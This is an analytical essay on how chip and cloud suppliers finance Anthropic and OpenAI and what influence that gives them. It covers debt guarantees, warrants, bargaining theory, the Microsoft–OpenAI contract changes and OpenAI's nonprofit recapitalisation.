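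The order of repayment determines who loses money if Anthropic defaults. Senior lenders lent $30 billion, and Broadcom has promised to cover most of any shortfall on their loans, up to a reported $29 billion. Junior lenders lent $4.5 billion with no such promise, and they get nothing until the senior lenders are fully repaid. Suppose Anthropic defaulted when the company owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for only $20 billion. The senior lenders would get that $20 billion plus $10 billion from Broadcom, and the junior lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion.

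Broadcom's promise makes borrowing cheaper. Most of the senior debt ($24 billion) pays 5.75% interest, while the junior debt pays 8.5%. If the promise explained the whole difference, it would save about $660 million a year in interest on that $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the promise's value, because senior lenders would accept a lower rate anyway in return for being repaid first.

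These promises have grown quickly. In October 2026, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a second deal of the same type, almost twice as large. Broadcom again supports the lenders who are repaid first, this time with a promise about the chips' future value.

Google has done something similar for data centres. Fluidstack will rent the buildings at Lake Mariner, a site that TeraWulf is developing, and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google agreed to protect TeraWulf's lenders against some of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf rather than in Anthropic.

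### AMD gives OpenAI its own shares

In October 2025, AMD instead gave its customer, OpenAI, warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to use the first of them when it deploys one gigawatt of AMD's chips, and the rest in stages as its purchases rise to six gigawatts and AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the last of which is $600. James reports in *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* that OpenAI has committed to all six gigawatts, with the first expected in the second half of 2026.

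At $600 a share, the full set of warrants would be worth about $96 billion. OpenAI could sell the shares as it earned them and spend the proceeds on more chips. The buyers of those shares would then be paying for OpenAI's compute. AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost, because they would own a smaller fraction of the company. If OpenAI failed before buying most of the chips, it would not earn most of the warrants, but AMD would lose the expected sales and whatever it had spent preparing for them.

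This deal counts against the funding argument, because AMD asked OpenAI for orders and got no stake in the company. A charity with no shares to sell could accept such an offer. But AMD had a special reason to be generous, because it was trying to win customers from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. In its agreement with Anthropic nine months later, AMD promised to buy shares in Anthropic instead of giving away its own.

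### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

Nvidia invests both in AI developers and in the cloud companies that rent chips to them. It bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026, which gave it 0.91% of the company. *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chip-Anmietung* (2026), an article in the Austrian business magazine *trend*, reports that Nvidia also owns stakes in OpenAI and in cloud companies, and that it rents computing capacity that those cloud companies have not found customers for.

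Under the last of these arrangements, a cloud company buys Nvidia's chips, partly with money that Nvidia invested in it, and rents them out. If it finds too few customers, Nvidia pays for the unused capacity. This shifts part of the risk of weak demand from the cloud company's lenders to Nvidia, but it can also leave Nvidia paying to use chips it has already counted as sold.

trend also passes on press reports that Nvidia was negotiating a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI. A guarantee of that size would change Nvidia's position far more than its shareholdings do. The most it can lose on its new Anthropic shares is the $10 billion it paid for them, but a guarantee could oblige it to find very large sums at the very moment when a major customer had stopped buying its chips.

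### The charge that the deals are circular

Critics object that chip makers' investments in developers come back to them as sales, which makes demand for chips look larger than it is. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost the chip maker $4 billion to produce. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit. Its cash has fallen by $4 billion, and it owns shares it bought for $10 billion. If the developer finds paying customers, those shares may well be a good investment. If it doesn't, the chip maker has given away chips that cost $4 billion to make and reported a profit on them. In the meantime, other companies may have built factories and data centres because the sales looked strong.

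The sums are now large enough to matter to the suppliers. Broadcom expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year, and trend puts Anthropic's share of Broadcom's 2027 AI revenue at around a third. KSL quotes Robert Leitao, a managing partner at the bank Rothschild & Co, as calling the financing a "concentrated bet" that two companies will earn enough to support it.

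The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report of November 2026 called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Reuters, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), reported the Bank's concern that these features make stress in one area more likely to spread to others. Reuters also reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

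Anthropic's deals support both points. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* notes that Google sells the chips in the $34.5 billion deal and owns part of Anthropic, while Broadcom designs the chips and guarantees the debt. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could in the same year lose its largest customer, have to pay the senior lenders, hold worthless rent notes and write off the $1 billion of Anthropic shares it bought at the IPO.

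The deals are also hard for outsiders to follow. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its partners had filed in 2026 and found eighteen separate relationships, only four of which are named in both sets of documents. Even when both sides report a deal, they may value it differently. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, $15.7 billion more than Anthropic did. Some difference is normal because Amazon holds the notes and Anthropic issued them, but nobody has explained a gap this large.

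### When vendor finance is ordinary

Defenders of these deals argue that sellers have long lent to buyers. Car makers lend people money to buy their cars, and the demand for those cars is still real. On this view, vendor finance is a problem when the buyer can't repay without further help from the seller, so an AI developer should be judged by whether it has enough revenue from customers with no stake in the deal.

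One way to approach this is to compare what each supplier has offered Anthropic with what Anthropic has promised to pay it:

| Supplier | Money or credit offered under 2026 agreements | Anthropic's commitment to the supplier | Offer as a share of the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $20 billion for shares, $15 billion of it conditional | At least $110.0 billion | 18% |
| Google | $30 billion for shares, of which $10 billion remains conditional | At least $121.3 billion | 25% |
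| Broadcom | $42 billion of rent notes and $1 billion for shares | $125.2 billion | 34% |

These proportions are upper limits, because Anthropic may never draw all the money and can spend what it gets from Amazon and Google elsewhere. They exclude investments from before 2026 and guarantees, which cost the supplier nothing unless somebody defaults. Even if Anthropic drew all the money and spent it with the suppliers that provided it, at least 65% of each bill would have to come from other sources.

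Some of the rest can come from customers, whose payments more than covered Anthropic's compute costs in the third quarter of 2026. This comparison slightly overstates Anthropic's position, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft also pay to use its models themselves. A strict test would subtract those payments, but not what the three companies' customers pay to use Anthropic's models through them. OpenAI would have done much worse on the same test in 2025, when its total costs were about 2.6 times its revenue.

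Compute prices also help show whether suppliers are creating demand with their own money. If they were, we would expect idle chips and falling rental prices. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals in the third quarter are hard to explain unless it had run short of compute. Nvidia's rental of unused capacity, however, is evidence that suppliers are funding demand, and an increase in such rentals would be a bad sign for the whole industry.

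Outside lenders' decisions provide further evidence about demand, since they lose money if they misjudge it. The junior lenders in the $34.5 billion deal lent $4.5 billion, relying on Anthropic and the racks alone. That is evidence of confidence, but it concerns only 13% of the debt. Broadcom was still supporting the senior lenders in October, when Anthropic's revenue was several times its level at the start of the year. If banks begin to lend on this scale without a supplier's promise, the case for calling the deals ordinary will be much stronger.

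The evidence does not support the claim that suppliers have artificially created Anthropic's demand for compute. The Bank of England's concern that financial stress could spread is harder to answer, because it applies even if the demand is real. Customers who are buying in 2026 could leave in 2028, and the same few companies would then take losses as sellers, lenders, guarantors and shareholders.

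Amazon also differs from a car maker that lends to its buyers, because it has a strong interest in how its customer is run. The car maker earns a profit on the car and interest on the loan, but has no stake in the buyer's other affairs. Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has committed to spend on Amazon's cloud through 2036. It therefore stands to gain or lose far more from Anthropic's share price than from Anthropic's orders.

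## What chip and cloud suppliers can demand

Amazon's stake gives it a strong interest in how Anthropic's managers run the company, and Microsoft has had a similar interest in OpenAI since 2019. The second premise of the funding argument is that suppliers of money or compute ask for returns or control. Their demand for returns is undisputed, but control is harder to judge, because a supplier may want it and fail to get it, or may get it through a contract without owning any voting shares.

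### What each side could do without the deal

A party's bargaining power depends mainly on how well it would do if the deal fell through. Suppose a developer could earn $100 million from a block of compute, and the supplier could rent the same block to somebody else for $50 million. If the developer has no other source of compute, it earns nothing without the deal. Any price between $50 million and $100 million leaves both sides better off, and if they split the gain equally, they settle on $75 million. Write v for what the compute earns the developer, s for what the supplier could get elsewhere, and d for what the developer would make without this supplier:

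price = (v + s − d) ÷ 2

Now a second supplier offers equivalent compute for $60 million. The developer could make $40 million by going there, so the first supplier's price falls to (100 + 50 − 40) ÷ 2, or $55 million. The developer gains $20 million from the second offer without ever accepting it. If moving its software would cost $20 million, though, d is only 20 and the price goes back up to $65 million. (The numbers are invented, and real bargainers may not split the gain equally.)

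A supplier can take its gain in forms other than cash. In this example, the developer with no alternative owes $75 million. If it has only $55 million, it might offer the supplier shares, exclusivity or a say in its decisions to cover the remaining $20 million.

Switching costs matter most after both sides have committed. The economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained hold-up in 1978 using a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay the owner of a press $5,500 a day, and the next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can demand a price cut of almost $2,000 a day, because the owner would still earn less from the next-best customer. Oliver Williamson stressed that this can happen even when many suppliers compete fiercely for the contract, because after a few years of adapting to each other, the winner and the customer have few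 good alternatives.

Either side of a compute contract can become dependent on the other. A cloud company that builds a data centre for one customer risks losing that customer, but a minimum-spend contract protects it. A developer that has written its software for one company's chips risks losing that supplier. A long contract protects the developer only for as long as it lasts.

### Why financiers want control

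Hold-up explains why a supplier might get better terms, but not why it would want a say in running the developer. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton gave the standard answer in 1992. In their model, an entrepreneur with no money needs an investor, and a decision will later arise that the contract cannot specify in advance. The entrepreneur cares about things besides money. If the investor can expect repayment whatever the entrepreneur decides, the entrepreneur can keep control. If not, the investor will ask for control, at least in the circumstances where the two would disagree.

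Suppose a developer needs $80 million to build a model. It can release the model at once and earn $100 million, or spend longer on safety tests and earn $60 million. An investor that left the choice to a cautious board might get back only $60 million, so it will either refuse to fund the model or insist on a say over the release. But if the cautious choice still earned $90 million, the investor could recover its money either way and would have much less reason to want control.

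The model suggests that developers have to give up the most control when their revenue is small and uncertain. Anthropic's history fits this only partly. According to press reports, Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in 2024, even though Anthropic's revenue was then a small fraction of today's. The two companies had other ways to limit their losses, including Anthropic's promises to buy their services.

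### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, can order companies to hand over internal documents even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what its staff learned from documents submitted up to September 2024. The staff could not publish confidential details, so most findings do not name the partnership concerned, and a finding about one may not apply to the other two.

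At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The staff noted that cloud companies used such rights to differing degrees.

Some contracts gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment. One in effect prevented the developer from releasing a model on its own service before releasing it on the partner's cloud. The developer also couldn't attract customers to its own service by offering a substantially better model. A term like this affects when and where a model comes out, but it doesn't let the supplier force a release the developer doesn't want.

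All three partnerships required the developer to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. By early 2025, public reports put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $8 billion and Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon at $4 billion or more. One cloud company had concluded that building capacity for its partner carried little risk, since it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money.

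The cloud companies also learned a lot about their partners. One received weekly data on revenue trends. One planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. This information is useful in research and also in bargaining, because a supplier that knows how fast a customer's revenue is growing has a good idea of what that customer would pay at renewal.

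Developers got a lot in return, including engineering help, access to the cloud companies' customers, and discounts sometimes much larger than those advertised. But switching clouds was slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later.

The FTC staff took no position on whether anyone had broken the law, and two of the commissioners agreed with the report only in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but had not moved from influence to control, so the CMA had no grounds for a merger investigation. In November 2024, the CMA had found that Google's partnership with Anthropic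 did not give Google even material influence. The test in merger law is whether one company has gained a certain degree of control over another, so a supplier can acquire considerable influence by contract without authorities having any power to undo the deal.

### How the Microsoft–OpenAI contract changed

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is the best test of the bargaining theory, because the two companies have rewritten it several times as OpenAI's alternatives improved.

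| Date | What Microsoft gave or gave up | What OpenAI gave or gave up |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Invested $1 billion | Made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider |
| January 2023 | Promised a much larger investment | Reaffirmed the exclusivity |
| January 2025 | Let OpenAI get new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it | Made a large new commitment to Azure |
| October 2025 | Gave up its right of first refusal on new compute; let OpenAI release some open-weight models | Promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services; extended Microsoft's rights to its models and products to 2032 |
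| April 2026 | Gave up its exclusive licence and the restrictions on selling through other clouds; accepted a cap on its share of OpenAI's revenue | Gave up its share of revenue from Microsoft; agreed that its own payments would run to 2030 whatever its technology achieves |

At first, OpenAI had few other places to get compute, while Microsoft had a strong fallback. During OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said his company had the people, compute, data and rights to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared.

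By October 2025, OpenAI was buying compute from several other companies, but it wanted Microsoft's support for its conversion into a PBC. Under the terms in Microsoft (2025), OpenAI could buy compute elsewhere without asking Microsoft first, but only after promising to spend $250 billion on Azure, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic later promised Amazon. Microsoft also received its 27% stake, worth roughly $135 billion, whereas its earlier claim on OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion.

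Even then, OpenAI could offer programmers direct access to its models only through Azure, except for US national security customers. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to the news site index.vn. The site also reported that OpenAI's chief revenue officer complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers. Later in April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud.

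Microsoft gave up its exclusivity soon after Amazon, a rival cloud company, had made a very large offer, as the theory predicts. The timing doesn't prove that the offer was the reason, and Microsoft also had less to lose by then. As The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* points out, Microsoft now profits mainly as a major shareholder, so it benefits from OpenAI's sales on any cloud.

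### The clause on artificial general intelligence

Microsoft's original contract with OpenAI gave it a licence only to technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had reached AGI, and could therefore cut off the company's largest investor from its most powerful systems.

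In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products after AGI, subject to safety guardrails, but OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI. Under the April 2026 amendment, that confirmation no longer ends the payments, which continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

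This is the clearest case in the contract's history of a supplier getting a safeguard removed, though the safeguard's value is uncertain. A board that declared AGI would probably have faced a lawsuit over the definition, and until recently it would also have cut off the company that supplied nearly all of OpenAI's compute. Still, the clause gave the decision to people with no stake in the profits. OpenAI gave up the clause in return for things its business needed, which is the kind of trade the funding argument predicts.

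### A supplier that is also a competitor

SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that develops the Grok models, rents Anthropic a large amount of compute while competing with it for customers. The deal began in May 2026 because Anthropic was severely short of compute, while SpaceX had unused capacity and wanted more revenue before its own share sale (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had technical trouble connecting the Colossus 1 data centre to its others. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said instead that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer site. On either account, the data centre was worth less to SpaceX than to Anthropic.

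*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms that each company has disclosed. As of June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and after three months either side could leave on 90 days' notice. By October, the companies had enlarged the deal to up to $120.5 billion in total, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither side can give notice until the initial periods under the two agreements end, in January and March 2027, so the earliest exits are around early April and the end of May.

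In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion a month on compute from all its suppliers. It will pay SpaceX almost that much each month once SpaceX is delivering full capacity. Anthropic's total spending will be higher by then, but it could hardly replace this much capacity in 90 days, since a new data centre takes far longer to build. It would have to rent from whoever had spare chips, probably at a high price, or serve fewer customers.

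SpaceX would also lose a large share of its revenue. Its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, accounted for about $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic paid $3.1 billion a month and SpaceX's other revenue stayed the same, Anthropic's share would be about half. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has warned that renting out compute might become more profitable than developing new AI.

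The effect of the 90-day clause depends on the market for chips. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other customers or use the capacity itself. It had a reason to say so, because it was arguing that it did not depend on the Anthropic contracts and so did not have to publish them. If that was true, SpaceX could ask for a higher price by threatening to leave, though Anthropic could use the same threat to ask for a lower price if chips became plentiful. Musk has said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, requested the short term.

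Musk also wrote in posts that SpaceX reserves the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*. He remarked that Musk would presumably decide whether the AI had caused such harm, and called the claimed right a new supply risk for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) found no such term in the press release and could not establish whether the contract contained one.

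If the contract does contain the clause, a competitor has a contractual right to judge how Anthropic's models behave. That right would matter most before the spring of 2027, when SpaceX becomes able to leave for any reason or none. From then on, Anthropic has to take Musk's opinion of its models into account whether or not the clause exists.

### Ownership caps and shares without votes

Amazon and Google are in a different position at Anthropic because they are large shareholders as well as suppliers. Their agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%. These caps look like protection for Anthropic, but as Zinner notes, each investor can waive its own. A limit that an investor can lift whenever it likes mainly protects the investor, perhaps from the legal duties and official attention that come with a larger holding. (The UK competition authority, for example, says it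 may examine shareholdings of 15% or more.)

Amazon already owns about 14.6% of Anthropic, above its cap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported a similar projection from the filing just before the shares began trading. Amazon may have waived part of the cap, or the cap may use a different share count. The second explanation seems more likely, since the cap kept Amazon from converting most of its convertible notes. If Amazon converted all of them, it would own roughly 24%.

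The lack of votes is a much stronger safeguard than the caps. Even with 24%, Amazon could not elect a director as long as its shares carried no votes. If Amazon sells the shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become voting shares, but the founders could still outvote the buyer with their 50.1%, and the trust would still elect a majority of the board.

Giving up votes also affects disclosure. Companies that sell shares to the public must list their principal shareholders and their dealings with related parties, and the rules define both groups by voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors observes that Anthropic's largest business relationships therefore fall outside the parts of the prospectus meant to reveal such ties. The prospectus describes them elsewhere, but outsiders have to piece the information together.

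### Suppliers depend on developers too

Some suppliers would be in serious trouble without their largest customers, which is the strongest reason to doubt that suppliers can dictate terms. OpenAI has signed compute contracts reportedly totaling about $750 billion, and Anthropic has signed contracts reportedly totaling about $900 billion. Few other customers could take over commitments of that size.

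Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of each Anthropic contract with the supplier's revenue. For Nscale, a young data-centre company, the contract is worth about 23 times its revenue. The figure is 63% for SpaceX and 39% for both Broadcom and Akamai, but only 4.1% for Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. Losing Anthropic could therefore harm Nscale far more than it could harm Amazon.

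The big cloud companies depend on AI developers more than revenue suggests, because their growth plans rely on contracts they have yet to fulfil. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of the future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is also worth about a third of Amazon's 2025 revenue. If Anthropic could not pay its bills, Amazon would have good reason to accept a smaller or later payment, because forcing Anthropic into bankruptcy could destroy the value of that stake.

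Anthropic has also spread its orders among several cloud companies and chip makers. This gives it a second offer, like the one that lowered the price in the numerical example, although software written for one type of chip needs extra work to run on another. The FTC staff noted that Amazon and Google offered their own AI chips only through their own clouds. Since then, Anthropic has been able to get Google's chips through Broadcom's financing deals, which should make it easier to keep using them without Google's cloud.

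Mutual dependence makes it less likely that a supplier will ruin a developer or take all its earnings. It does much less to ease the worry about oversight, because Amazon and Anthropic both need Anthropic's revenue to grow. A trustee who wanted to sacrifice revenue for safety would disappoint both the company's suppliers and its managers.

### Influence without votes

Suppliers influence OpenAI and Anthropic through the terms a compute contract has to settle, which are delivery, price and renewal. They have almost no formal power over either company's board.

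A developer loses customers when computing capacity arrives late, even if it pays nothing until then. In October 2026, Sean reports, Microsoft told investors that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Nothing suggests that Microsoft delayed it on purpose. But a cloud company short of chips has to choose whom to serve first, and all three big cloud companies also need chips for their own models. Anthropic's right to cancel undelivered capacity saves it money but doesn't replace the capacity it needs for training.

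Outsiders can hardly judge whether suppliers overcharge. Rijo examined the contracts published with Anthropic's prospectus and found that chip prices were redacted, as were the capacity targets on which Amazon's money depends. The best clue is that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. SpaceX received almost exactly that amount from its largest customer that quarter, so it probably supplied most of the compute. If so, Anthropic paid heavily because it needed capacity quickly, as the bargaining theory predicts.

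Anthropic also sells through the cloud companies. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces, which bill the customers, deduct a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes. A developer that sells this way could put its sales at risk if it quarrelled with one of them over compute.

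A supplier can ask for new terms when a contract comes up for renewal, including terms about how the developer behaves. Anthropic's contracts with the three big cloud companies last until 2033 or later, and it can hold them to those contracts in the meantime. Its position is much weaker with SpaceX, a competitor that will be able to renegotiate every few months from early 2027. The long contracts protect Anthropic better from new demands, but they oblige it to keep paying even if its revenue falls, while the short SpaceX contract lets either company leave.

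Non-voting shares and ownership caps do not protect a developer from these demands, because its board needs compute no matter who elects it. The second premise is therefore right about returns and partly right about control. Suppliers have obtained exclusivity, early information, preferential access to models and, at OpenAI, the removal of a clause that favoured the charity. They have not obtained the power to choose directors, and the Microsoft contract shows that a developer can regain some of its commercial freedom when other suppliers want its business.

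## Control by a nonprofit: OpenAI

A charity has held the power to choose OpenAI's directors since OpenAI set up a for-profit business in 2019, so none of OpenAI's suppliers has won that power. This makes OpenAI the best test of the funding argument's premises that some structures cannot give investors what they ask for and that developers with those structures must fall behind or change form. OpenAI has changed form twice, and the charity gave up most of what made the structure unusual, but it still appoints the board.

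### Why a charity has no shares to sell

A charity may make a profit but may not distribute it to owners, a rule that Hansmann (1980) named the nondistribution constraint. A charity therefore cannot sell investors a share of its profits. The founders of OpenAI, Inc., the original charity, incorporated it as a "non-stock corporation", which has no shares. Its certificate of incorporation, reproduced in OpenAI (2017), also excludes "the private gain of any person" from its purpose. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, quotes this phrase in criticizing OpenAI's later plans.

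A charity can still accept gifts, charge for services and borrow. Paying interest at a fair rate doesn't count as sharing profits, because interest is a cost, like rent. But a research laboratory with no product can't show lenders how it would repay them.

The usual way around the rule is for the charity to set up a company that sells shares. Suppose the charity owns 20% of the company, investors own 80%, and the company pays out $100 million of profit. The investors receive their $80 million from the company, so the charity itself distributes nothing. The charity receives $20 million, which it must spend on its purpose.

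This works only if the charity gets fair value for what it puts into the company, such as research, staff and a well-known name. If it accepts too small a stake, it has in effect given charitable property to investors. Disputes about OpenAI's structure have therefore often been about how much the charity should receive.

### What donors gave

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others launched OpenAI in December 2015. Griffin (2025) recounts in *Who should control AI?* that they hoped for $1 billion in pledges so they could develop AI without investors. Three years later they had raised $137 million, while Google, Amazon and Meta were spending far more. That $137 million would cover about ten days of OpenAI's spending on research compute at its 2024 rate.

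Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). If that figure and the total for donations cover the same years, more than a quarter of the money came from one person, who left the board in 2018. Relying on gifts meant OpenAI did not answer to shareholders, but it still depended on a few rich people.

### Capped returns

OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in 2019 because donations fell short. The subsidiary gave investors and employees a share of its profits up to a cap, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Griffin puts the cap at 100 times the sum invested, but the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI never fully disclosed its size.

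The charity's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on the board's members. Everyone who joined or invested also accepted an operating agreement, which Frazier quotes, under which the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

Capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment did little to deter them in 2019, because few expected to reach that limit. The cap became a serious obstacle for OpenAI only once the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars and new investors could imagine reaching it.

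### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that Altman was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him left. (Griffin writes that the whole board went, but Adam D'Angelo, one of those directors, stayed and still appears on the list of directors in OpenAI's *Our structure*.)

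Shareholders could not remove OpenAI's directors, because Microsoft and the other investors had no votes and the directors chose their own successors. The board still reinstated Sam Altman days after firing him in November 2023, because the staff could have moved to Microsoft and left the nonprofit in control of a company without employees.

More than 700 employees, nearly the entire staff, signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. Many of them had money at stake. The press reported that employees had been about to sell shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, which the dismissal put in doubt. It is hard to know how much this mattered, because an employee who trusted Altman more than the board would have signed the same letter. In the letter, they accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI. Still, the employees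 held those stakes because the charity had created a for-profit subsidiary four years earlier. To the extent that money motivated them, the episode supports the funding argument, because people with earnings rights prevailed, without casting a vote, over people with control rights.

Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable by offering to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team. The staff said they would follow. The offer meant that 700 people could have continued their research together, using Microsoft's compute and its rights to OpenAI's technology, instead of looking for jobs separately and leaving that research behind. Microsoft had those rights because it had paid for OpenAI's compute.

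The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They never gave the staff or the public a detailed account of what Altman had concealed, and one of them soon publicly regretted the decision. If they had presented a documented case against Altman, they might have kept part of the staff on their side, and Microsoft would have found it more awkward to hire him.

Altman's return probably depended on the staff's threat to leave, Microsoft's offer to hire them, and the board's failure to explain why it fired him. If the staff had stayed, Microsoft would have gained only two executives, whom OpenAI could have replaced. The staff would have had nowhere to go as a group without Microsoft's offer, and fewer of them might have wanted to leave if the board had explained its decision.

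According to Stokel-Walker, the later independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust had prompted the dismissal, not concern about AI safety, although people often describe the crisis as a clash between safety and profit. The episode is therefore poor evidence on whether investors would let a charity hold back a dangerous model. It does strongly suggest that the power to dismiss a chief executive is much weaker when the staff and the main supplier can leave with him.

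### The plan to end nonprofit control

By the autumn of 2024 OpenAI wanted to end the charity's control. Under the plan it announced that December, a public benefit corporation would run the business, while the charity would hold shares and fund projects in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's leaders described the change as necessary to secure more investment, according to the Future of Life Institute. SoftBank, which was leading a $40 billion funding round, said it could cut its investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

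Press reports in January 2025 put the charity's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calculates that this was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations one uses.

Former employees, law professors and nonprofit groups objected to the plan, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California were the ones with the power to stop it. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, and in both states the attorney general supervises charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in this case means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment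 bank Moelis to examine the finances.

OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May 2025 and agreed that the charity would stay in control. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) said in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had always complied with its legal obligations. In September OpenAI announced that the charity would get a stake worth more than $100 billion, and again gave the need for capital as a reason for restructuring.

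### The October 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. All capped interests became ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, and employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47% of the company.

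| Stage | Funding need stated | What investors could get | What the charity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 charity | $1 billion in pledges | Nothing | Everything |
| 2019 subsidiary | More than donors would give | Profits up to a cap | Full control and all profits above the caps |
| December 2024 plan (dropped) | Further investment | Uncapped shares and control through an ordinary PBC | A minority stake |
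| October 2025 recapitalisation | The capital "required to accomplish our mission" | Uncapped shares, with a limited power to remove directors | 26%, a warrant, the power to appoint the board, and a veto on safety matters |

The Foundation also received a warrant for more shares, which it can use if OpenAI's share price has grown more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year. The further the price rises above tenfold, the more shares the Foundation gets.

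Critics and defenders disagree about whether this was a fair price, mainly because they disagree about how valuable OpenAI will become. According to press reports from 2023, the charity previously owned only about 2% of the subsidiary, plus the right to everything above the caps. Write V for the total the company eventually pays out, and K for the total at which the caps take effect. Leaving out the warrant and later share sales, the charity's old and new claims compare as follows:

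old claim = 0.02K + (V − K)

new claim = 0.26V

The charity would receive the same amount under the old and new terms if the total payout were about 1.32 times the level at which the caps take effect. Suppose that level were $1 trillion (an invented figure, since OpenAI has not disclosed the real one). On a total payout of $1 trillion, the charity would receive $20 billion under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. On a payout of $3 trillion, it would receive about $2 trillion under the old terms and $780 billion under the new ones.

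The charity therefore did well out of the exchange if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but badly if it becomes the most valuable company in history. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, assumes something close to the second case and argues that the charity had owned most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. The caps were also meant for this case, since OpenAI had promised that any outsized profits from artificial general intelligence would benefit humanity.

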